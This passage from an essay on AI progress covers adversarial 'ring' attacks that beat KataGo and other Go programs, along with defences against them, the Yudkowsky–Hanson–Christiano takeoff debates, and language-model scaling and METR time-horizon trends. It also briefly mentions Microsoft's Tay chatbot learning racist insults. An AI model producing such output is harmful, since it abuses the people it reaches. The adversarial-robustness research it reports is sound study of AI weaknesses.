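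DeepMind's own programs probably had the same flaw, though nobody outside the company can check. The programs that lost to rings include close copies of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues also describe an attack by Timbers and colleagues on a private replica of AlphaZero, trained with the original code. The attack won 90% of games when the replica didn't search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. With 800 simulations, the replica could have been anywhere from as strong as a top-300 professional to slightly better than any human. DeepMind gave AlphaZero far more search in its published matches, so it is unknown how easy the flaw would have been to exploit in a match.

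### Attempts at a repair

Wu began patching KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours preparing positions with rings, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games when KataGo searched. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations, and it still used rings to win.

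Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including several people from the original study, tested three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

The first was Wu's patch, which had by then been running for at least a year. A new adversary used a different trick against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking stones back. Wu added examples of this to the training, and the trick stopped working. The win rate of a ring attack fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which made bigger rings and won 75% of games.

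For the second defence, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but it could not beat the next adversary trained to attack it.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged rings. The researchers trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, until it played at about the level of top professionals. It also lost to rings. In one position it gave White an 80% chance of winning, but only 2% after a one-stone change broke the ring.

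| Defended program | Best-known new attack | Program's simulations per move | Attack's win rate | Attack's training, as share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Small ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
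| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(The last figure is so high because the transformer had only a short training run. Most of the attack's computing had gone into the original adversary, which the researchers adapted.)

The defences helped somewhat. Most of the new attacks won less often than the original one, and some became weaker when KataGo searched more. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114. Tseng and colleagues think that a program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, but most of the compute goes into producing those attacks.

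The researchers also noticed that KataGo had to learn each variation of the ring almost separately. A person would see the rings from all nine rounds as the same trick, and someone who can beat one can beat them all. The researchers ruled out the type of network as the sole cause and suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots.

Another group had more success changing the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a mixture of the two designs cut the original adversary's average success from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attacks to future work, though, and KataGo's history shows that a program can resist an old attack and still lose to a new one. Newer research has moved towards methods that find weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID,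 which searches for situations a program handles badly and does not need to train an opponent.

### What "superhuman" should mean

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the original study, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". For Go, it seems right to conclude only that the programs are far better than any human in normal games but worse than an amateur in some positions that an opponent can deliberately create.

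Tseng and colleagues' definition of "human-robust" supposes an observer who knows everything and can choose when to hand a program's decisions to an ordinary skilled person without hindsight. A program isn't human-robust if that person would consistently do much better. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard, because an amateur could avoid the fatal mistakes virtually every time. By this measure, Go programs still hadn't finished crossing the human range in 2024, eight years after Lee Sedol lost.

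Ord's claim that AlphaZero far surpassed any human within hours therefore needs the words "in normal play". The evidence weakens the claim that human knowledge turned out to be unnecessary even more. Tens of millions of self-play games didn't teach KataGo's public networks to count the liberties of a ring, which human players learn early, so the researchers had to teach them.

A rare flaw doesn't change how quickly the programs' average strength rose, which is the basis for using Go as evidence of fast progress. Even after nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo had an estimated rating of about 5,000, more than 1,100 points above the highest human rating on record. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their program found it. The program needed a million games against a frozen opponent to do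 so. Lee Sedol had only five games against AlphaGo, which was not available for practice. Anyone who could play a million games against Lee without him adapting would probably find a weakness in his play too.

The last part of the reply is only partly right. Pelrine beat a bot whose network the researchers had never probed, and others beat Fine Art, whose code is private. An attacker needs free access to some program, but not necessarily the one under attack. Once the trick is known, keeping a program secret doesn't help much if it learned the same way as the public ones.

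This vulnerability matters more for the idea that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else than for the speed of progress. KataGo's lead in average strength didn't protect it from an opponent trained with a tenth of its computing power. But that opponent needed KataGo to stay fixed, and a system that kept learning while others probed it would be harder to beat this way. Tseng and colleagues list such defences among the things to try next.

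## Does a jump in Go say anything about general AI?

A jump in Go is weak evidence that general AI will arrive suddenly. Such jumps would be common if AI as a whole advanced by leaps, but they would also happen if AI advanced steadily overall and the leaps came in small fields where few people had worked hard. That fairly describes computer Go before DeepMind took it up. Most of the serious argument about this came from Yudkowsky, Hanson and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI.

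Yudkowsky and Hanson had disagreed since their 2008 debate. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention giving people a starting point for the next. He doubted that an AI system's basic design, or "architecture", would matter much, and put more weight on accumulated knowledge of each subject and on specialised components that many companies would make and sell to each other. Yudkowsky thought a better design had mattered a lot in the step from chimpanzees to humans. Hanson saw that step as a one-time gain that let people start accumulating knowledge as a culture.

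### The March 2016 post

While AlphaGo was still playing Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argued that events were going his way.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that Mars had gone from one person to overpopulated in only five months, the time between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. He thought progress might be similarly fast later with a more general algorithm. A company might get an exciting result, add researchers and computing power, and have something much more important a few months later. Hardware would also keep improving, so each new insight could use more computing power.

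He also argued that the gain was local, meaning that one company had made it alone. As far as he knew, DeepMind hadn't worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and its design kept Monte Carlo tree search but mostly started over, using few of the refinements that made the older programs strong. In 2008 he had pointed out that AI companies didn't trade components. Hanson had replied that this would change as AI got better, but companies still weren't trading components even though AI had improved.

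That is a fair objection to Hanson's prediction. But DeepMind did depend on ideas that other laboratories published. The residual blocks that later added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero came from image-recognition research at Microsoft, and tree search came from Coulom.

Yudkowsky made a bolder claim about the human range, that an AI is nearly always much worse than people at a task or much better. He wrote that AlphaGo had been roughly level with the best human players for "a week in late January". As a rough check, AlphaGo gained 595 points on DeepMind's ratings in the 22 weeks between the two matches, or about 27 a week. If we count a program as level with a champion while it would win between a quarter and three-quarters of their games, that band is about 380 points wide. At its average pace, AlphaGo would take 14 weeks to cross it, which is still quick but much longer than a week.

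Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated his post. The loss most undermined his advice to people who thought they had seen AlphaGo make a mistake. He had compared them to people who think they can spot a profitable pattern in share prices by eye. After game 4 he concluded that many of AlphaGo's moves only looked stupid, but a few actually were stupid.

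He called this condition the Kasparov Window, in which play is partly superhuman but still flawed enough for a human to understand, exploit and sometimes beat. He allowed that the window might be wider than he had thought, and expected to know in a few years, when there were several debugged superhuman Go programs to study. By early 2023 there were several strong ones, and Pelrine was beating them with a ring strategy, so the window in Go was very wide. This doesn't weaken his points about speed or about one company acting alone, which didn't depend on AlphaGo playing flawlessly.

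### Hanson on lumps

Hanson replied that progress looks lumpy or smooth depending on how much of it you add together. A firm with a small, secretive team can sometimes make one product much better in a single step. Such big lumps are rare, and most of the value in most products comes from many small improvements found in practice. A nation grows fairly steadily because the lumps average out across its many firms.

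Hanson then asked whether general AI would be more like a nation or a product. A system with roughly human ability at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy would be as broad as a nation, while a Go program is only as broad as a product. So AlphaGo could be a big gain by a small team, as Yudkowsky said, and still be ordinary in the history of software. Hanson invited the other side to collect a dataset of software projects and show that some class of AI programs brings gains that are both unusually large and unusually general. AI Impacts' survey of technology trends is the closest thing to that dataset, but it measures the size of jumps, not their generality.

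A reader of Hanson's blog gave an example from Arimaa, a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers. The program that won the prize challenge against human players had gained about 400 Elo points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few others added 25 to 35, and many small changes added the rest.

Hanson's comparison works only if general ability is a collection of many separate abilities, like the skills in a nation's economy. Yudkowsky denied that, and later pointed out that humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. If general ability comes mostly from one thing, a single team could find it, and adding up thousands of products is the wrong model. AlphaGo could only play Go, so it couldn't settle which view is right.

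### AlphaGo Zero and the 2017 post

AlphaGo Zero could at least be relevant to general AI, because it was much stronger than AlphaGo and had a simpler design. In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that this was some evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, the knowledge that people have built up in each field should protect the world against rapid gains. But AlphaGo Zero improved after discarding everything humans knew about Go. Yudkowsky also repeated his point about one laboratory pulling ahead.

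The new part of the post concerned self-improvement, on which Yudkowsky had based most of his case in 2008. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any of them. People had done this by improving and simplifying the design, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

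Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI. He also admitted that he wouldn't have predicted it and had lost money betting against such fast gains. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

Yudkowsky expected people to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise alone. He answered that humans learned in the same closed system and still took centuries to play well. People who make this objection, he wrote, must assume that the wider world holds facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days, and that the AI couldn't quickly learn those facts from us. He asked them to write these assumptions down and watch for evidence against them.

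AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days because a simulated game of Go takes very little time. But in biology, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human researcher still has to wait for the cells to grow.

Two years is also rather slow for foom, and Facebook had a working copy of AlphaZero within seven months.

### One more tool

Hanson answered that the issue was how fast one AI system might improve compared with the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought that progress averaged over those tasks had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

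Hanson agreed that AlphaGo Zero was simple and powerful. But computer science already had many simple, powerful and fairly general tools. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes better predictions than people can in many fields. None of these tools brought general AI close. When programmers need software that does many things, they combine such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity becomes the hard part. Hanson saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed, so he thought one narrow system could offer little evidence either way.

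Several readers thought Hanson had gone too far. One argued that earlier chess and Go programs had been the complicated combinations he described, that AlphaGo Zero had replaced much of that detail with one method, and that this should count for at least a little. Hanson held to his view that the world had gained just one more general tool.

That reader seems right. If simple methods kept replacing complicated ones in field after field, Hanson's view would be hard to defend, and AlphaGo Zero was one such case. Another participant, who leaned towards Hanson's view, named two observations that would change their mind: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long run of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex. People can check for the second, and Go supplied only one data point.

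### What Go has that most problems lack

Hanson's reply didn't depend on the details of Go, but other people's arguments did. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed the features that made Go a good fit for DeepMind's methods. The rules are fixed, nothing is hidden from the players, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, games are short, and the score is clear.

In *From AlphaGo to Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Edward Tsang compared Go with medical diagnosis. A Go program can see the whole board, while a doctor has to decide which tests to order, and each test costs money. The program also has only one aim, but a doctor wants to make an accurate diagnosis, keep the cost down and spare the patient discomfort, and the patient may have views about staying in hospital. Nobody can say what the best trade-off is, so there is no single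 score to learn from. Go players also take turns, whereas in most of life you have to work out when to act as well as what to do.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) quotes Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who called games "a very, very unusual thing" and doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over easily outside them. His example of a badly chosen goal was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay was meant to engage people, and it learned that racist insults did that best. Microsoft took it down in less than a day.

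Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, said that all the famous results came from settings that a computer could simulate perfectly. A simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics but doesn't capture what happens when surfaces touch, so the arm needs real practice to learn to screw on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly stressed the huge difference between having a true model of an environment and having to estimate one.

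These features haven't all mattered equally. AI programs quickly overcame hidden information, which had looked like a serious obstacle. In January 2017 a program called Libratus beat four professionals at a two-player form of poker, finishing $1.7 million ahead after 20 days. In 2018 Quanta Magazine still listed StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see most of the map, as beyond AI. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league the next year.

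The need for many attempts and an automatic score has held up. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy gave three conditions for a task that an AI can practise: the AI must be able to start again, make many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. Hidden information, turn-taking and fixed rules are no longer on the list.

Short games matter more as a source of good feedback than as a strict condition. The introduction to *Eric Jang*, a podcast episode about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, calls AlphaGo the cleanest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play. But it notes that a simple form of reinforcement learning in language models has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in one attempt mattered. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, and AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a better answer to copy at each move.

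The lists are good reasons not to expect AI to improve as fast everywhere as it did at Go. But they don't address Yudkowsky's point that people had the same advantages at Go and learned much more slowly. They suggest that when a task does allow large amounts of practice and automatic scoring, programs may pass people quickly. How much of the economy consists of such tasks, or could be turned into them, is a separate question. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Quanta Magazine that self-play would become more important, and faster hardware gives engineers a reason to pose more problems as games.

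A jump doesn't always need these features, either. Quanta Magazine described how protein folding might become a game in which a program tries to beat its own best score. But DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a big advance on the problem in 2020 after learning mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out. Yudkowsky later cited AlphaFold 2 alongside AlphaGo as a case of one laboratory shocking a whole field.

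### Few people had tried

Christiano accepted that Go had jumped but explained it differently. He expects steady progress in fields where many people are working hard, and thinks many people will work hard on anything worth a lot of money. He expects jumps in neglected fields, where the first serious team can still find easy improvements. Before DeepMind, a single programmer had written most of the Go program Zen. In his view, AlphaGo was a jump because Go had passed from lone programmers to a large laboratory.

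He argued that general AI won't be a neglected field, because long before anyone builds it, weaker versions will be earning a great deal of money and companies will be spending heavily to improve them. A newcomer would have to outdo all that spending to pull ahead. In 2021 he expected the investment to reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

Yudkowsky disputed this in online exchanges with Christiano that autumn. He wrote that the sort of person who found Christiano's argument convincing had also believed Hanson in 2008 and then been surprised by AlphaGo. Christiano called this frustrating and condescending. He said AlphaGo hadn't surprised him much, and that if his view kept failing, Yudkowsky should be able to name in advance something it would get wrong. Yudkowsky replied that being unsurprised afterwards wasn't enough, and that Christiano should have said so publicly beforehand.

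They were both right about that, because neither had a forecast of AlphaGo on record. Christiano said he would have plotted Elo ratings against time and research spending and expected the curve to continue. To forecast AlphaGo Zero, he would have needed to know how playing strength changes when a large team replaces one programmer, but he thought most reasonable curves would have been roughly right. He said he hadn't studied the history closely and shouldn't get much credit for this. Yudkowsky said he had gone along with what he remembered as the superforecasters' low odds on AlphaGo and changed his mind after it won.

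Christiano's estimate of the jump also grew as they talked. He first put DeepMind's best program about six years ahead of schedule. Then he worked it through again:

1. The program was about 3,200 Elo points above the best programs of 2012.
2. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
3. About five years had passed, so it was 11 years ahead.
4. Faster hardware during play explained at least two of those years, and self-play ratings exaggerate gaps at the top.

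This gave him seven to nine years, and his final best guess was about ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five. That is close to the twelve years that Master's rating implies at one dan a year. Yudkowsky distrusted the whole method, saying that somebody can always find a measure in hindsight on which events look smooth.

Chess is a better test of Christiano's view, because people had worked seriously on chess programs for decades. When he asked Yudkowsky what a graph of chess strength over time would look like, Yudkowsky, who said he had no strong opinion, guessed a small jump around Deep Blue, a plateau, and another jump when AlphaZero and similar programs arrived. The Swedish rating list shows no such pattern, and adding AlphaZero would probably change little. Chess programs improved smoothly, while Go programs, which had been neglected, improved suddenly, as Christiano would expect.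 But these are only two games, and he was explaining the Go result after it had happened.

### Could the important field be a neglected one?

Yudkowsky's best reply was that the idea behind general AI might come from an area of research that few people were following. In November 2021 he brought up EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. By one estimate, a version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well.

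Christiano didn't find that extraordinary. He guessed that the record had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was near the trend. Few researchers had been trying to break the two-hour Atari record, and doing so had almost no commercial value. Yudkowsky answered that people neglect things all the time, and that a field could look just like that shortly before it produced general AI.

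Christiano agreed that his view depended on this. He said anything close to general AI would attract far more work than language models did in 2021. He also told Yudkowsky that a big, valuable application of AI would count against his view if it came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field, especially if the application was very valuable and the field nearly empty. AlphaGo came from a clever insight in a fairly empty field, but it was worth very little money.

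Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether general AI has a threshold. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before its chain reaction became self-sustaining, the reactor was close to that point but produced hardly any power. Christiano thought that the first AI able to improve itself would do so slowly, and that later ones would do it faster. Go provides little evidence for a threshold. The programs became stronger with better design and more computing, and in Jones's study of Hex, strength rose smoothly with training compute.

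Christiano and Yudkowsky sometimes disagreed less than their tone suggested. Christiano said that if AI research itself improved the way AlphaZero did, takeoff would be extremely fast. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part in the discussion, recalled that Yudkowsky had allowed for a takeoff of a couple of years if it went like the scaling-up of AlphaGo. She pointed out that this was basically what Christiano believed.

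### How far should one jump move you?

Bayes' rule is a way to put numbers on all this. It starts with the odds you gave to two theories, and multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is on one theory than on the other:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if theory A) / P(evidence if theory B)

This example uses invented numbers only to illustrate the reasoning. Theory A is that general AI will arrive in a fast takeoff, and theory B is that it will arrive gradually. The example starts with the two theories equally likely. It assumes that any one field of AI had a 40% chance of a jump like Go's during the 2010s if A is true, and a 20% chance if B is true.

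new odds = 1 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 2

The jump in Go would raise your probability for the fast theory from 50% to 67%, or odds of two to one.

People will disagree about the 20% chance of such a jump under steady progress. On Hanson's view, a Go program behaves like any other product, so a jump is equally likely under both theories and the estimate stays at 50%. Someone who thinks steady progress would almost never allow such a jump might replace the 20% with 5%, which gives odds of eight to one, or 89%. But 5% looks too low. AI Impacts found jumps of ten years' progress in about half of its trends, which is too many for such jumps to be that rare, even though it had picked trends likely to have them. Yudkowsky's lost bet is a reason to lower the other number, the chance of the jump if progress is sudden. An event supports a theory only in proportion to how likely the theory made it beforehand,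 and he had bet that progress would be slower.

This calculation treats Go as if somebody had chosen it as the test before the match. People on both sides were also watching chess, poker, image recognition, translation, driving and more, and whichever field had jumped would have become the famous example. With n fields, the evidence is then only that at least one of them jumped:

P(at least one jump) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

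where p is the 40% or the 20%. The update shrinks quickly as n grows.

| Fields that could have supplied the example | Chance of at least one jump, fast theory | Chance of at least one jump, gradual theory | Ratio | Probability of fast theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 3 | 78% | 49% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 99% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

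With ten candidates, a jump somewhere is nearly certain on either theory, and learning that it happened tells you almost nothing.

It would be better to count the fields that didn't jump as well. On the same made-up numbers, one jump in ten fields would lower the probability of the fast theory to 13%, three in ten would leave it at 52%, and four in ten would raise it to 74%. So the useful number is the share of fields that jumped, which is close to what Hanson asked for in 2016. Nobody in these exchanges had that number. Chess didn't have a ten-year jump, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet appeared. (The calculation also assumes that the fields are independent and that each tells you equally much about general AI. Neither is true, since the same methods spread through most of them.)

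Yudkowsky and Christiano made one forecast that avoids the problem of choosing evidence after the outcome is known. In late 2021 they estimated the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%. Christiano's was under 4% at first, and he later raised it to 8%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

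By Bayes' rule, that result should at least double the odds you give to Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's, or quadruple them if you use Christiano's first number. This update is at least as big as the one from Go before discounting Go for being chosen as an example afterwards, and here both men had given their numbers in advance. But the question was only how soon AI would win the medal, and fast, steady progress could have achieved that as easily as a sudden jump.

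## Did language models improve by jumps or along a trend?

Language models have improved mostly along trends, and those trends became steeper around 2024. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training, and most of the argument over takeoff has moved from games to language models. Their biggest step equals roughly one to four years of earlier progress, depending on which trend you extend, compared with five to eight years for AlphaGo.

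### Learning from human text

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of words that people wrote, and each training step adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results such as solving a problem correctly or giving a useful reply. AlphaGo also learned from human games first and self-play second. AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games, but no leading language model has skipped pretraining on human text.

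A single language model also covers many tasks. DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each board game, while the same GPT-4 could translate a letter, fix a program and explain a tax rule. Nobody can measure all of those abilities with one Elo rating from a tournament, so researchers combine the results of many tests. If Hanson was right that lumps average out, the combined measure should look smoother than any one of those tests.

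Language models have also spent years inside the human range. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam. In November 2026, models could finish long programming tasks, but when they designed tests of other AI systems, staff at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Go programs took two or three years to get from the level of the best amateurs to that of the best professionals. Language models passed most people at some tasks before 2023 and haven't caught up with experts at others.

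### Scaling laws, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The smoothest measure of a language model is its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. People often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how loss falls as models grow. With enough data and a large enough network, it follows a power law in training compute:

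loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next factor of ten cuts the remaining loss by about 11% again. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Jones later found similarly smooth scaling in Hex.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion and nearly the same design. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph and then become incoherent, while GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the power law.

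In a 2020 comment on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the post could also describe GPT-2 and GPT-3. He argued that a simple off-the-shelf design with a lot of compute had beaten more specialised methods, then improved greatly a year later just by becoming bigger. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, because GPT-3 didn't hold the record on many individual tasks. In 2021 he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, unless somebody had a stronger system in private.

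GPT-3 fits a trend better than AlphaGo did. OpenAI had already measured how its language models improved with more compute, and it got a better model by using more. A jump in ability would then need a jump in compute, and GPT-3's training took about as many operations as AlphaGo Zero's had in 2017, counting self-play. Even a secret project that used ten thousand times as much compute as anyone else would be only a little under four years ahead at the pace of growth OpenAI reported in 2018, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity.

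OpenAI forecast parts of the performance of GPT-4, released in 2023, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict, and those had become the subject of a dispute.

### Emergent abilities

GPT-3 was good at arithmetic, and smaller versions of it were not. In OpenAI's test of two-digit addition, the second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, was right about half the time, and the full model was right every time. Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that you couldn't predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tasks, models stayed near the level of random guessing while training compute grew by orders of magnitude, then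 improved sharply.

If AI abilities generally arrived suddenly, a dangerous skill might be missing from one model and present in the next, and we could not predict it from the smooth trend in loss. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor would also be more plausible.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave a deflating explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exam that gives credit only for a perfect answer records p^5. In this invented example, each digit improves at a steady pace:

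| Training compute | Chance of each digit being right | Chance of a perfect five-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 3% |
| 10× | 60% | 8% |
| 100× | 70% | 17% |
| 1,000× | 80% | 33% |
| 10,000× | 90% | 59% |
| 100,000× | 99% | 95% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the right-hand column looks like a skill that appears late and suddenly. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the sudden gains became gradual. On a large public collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The team also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a harsh enough score.

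Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, and the reply doesn't make the effect harmless. A payment with one wrong digit is still wrong, so for many purposes the right-hand column is the one that matters. Partial credit helps a forecaster who knows which smooth quantity to watch and what level it has to reach, but people usually work that out afterwards.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal loss. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular value, even with a continuous score. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains most of the famous cases of sudden improvement, but probably not all of them. The remaining thresholds are for individual tasks, and no one has shown a threshold at which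 a whole range of abilities appears together.

### A combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the closest thing language models have to a general rating. It combines scores from dozens of benchmarks on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 series, write out long chains of working before they answer, which they learned to do largely through reinforcement learning.

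In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The two analyses differ more on the date of the increase than on its size.

Whether o1 was also a jump depends on the usual choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 in June 2024, and o1 reached 142.7 that December. AI Impacts' method gives these sizes for three versions of the earlier rate:

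| Earlier trend | Points a year | Size of the jump to o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate before April 2024 | 8 | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI's rate for non-reasoning models | 6 | 1.6 years |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet only | 3 | 3.7 years |

The rate in the last row comes from a slow stretch of fifteen months, much as the half-a-dan rate for Go came from the slow years before AlphaGo. The resulting jump is still smaller than Go's. o1 had a clearer effect on the slope, since the record kept climbing at the new rate for at least the next two years.

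The newest record is a little above that line. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line through the published records, extended to November, reaches about 168, so Fable 5.2 was about six points, or five months, ahead of trend. Its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about four months of progress at the usual pace, without subtracting the time between the two releases.

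### How long a task can a model finish?

METR uses a measure that is easier to picture. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks and then see which tasks an AI system can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If h is the horizon and t the time a task takes a person, the fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

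where k controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The curve is the Elo formula in another guise, with tasks in place of opponents. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, when they finish it at all.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. An exponential fits METR's data from 2019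 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but the growth rate has clearly increased.

METR had trouble measuring the newest models with its task suite in 2026. Version 1.1, released in January, had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. On designing tests, the best models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above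 it in a year.

The time-horizon scale can also produce apparent jumps, for much the same reason that exam scoring did. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. In the refit, tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on the scale. A model that improved steadily would seem to jump as its horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

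The overall trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the estimate for any single model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans to METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong.

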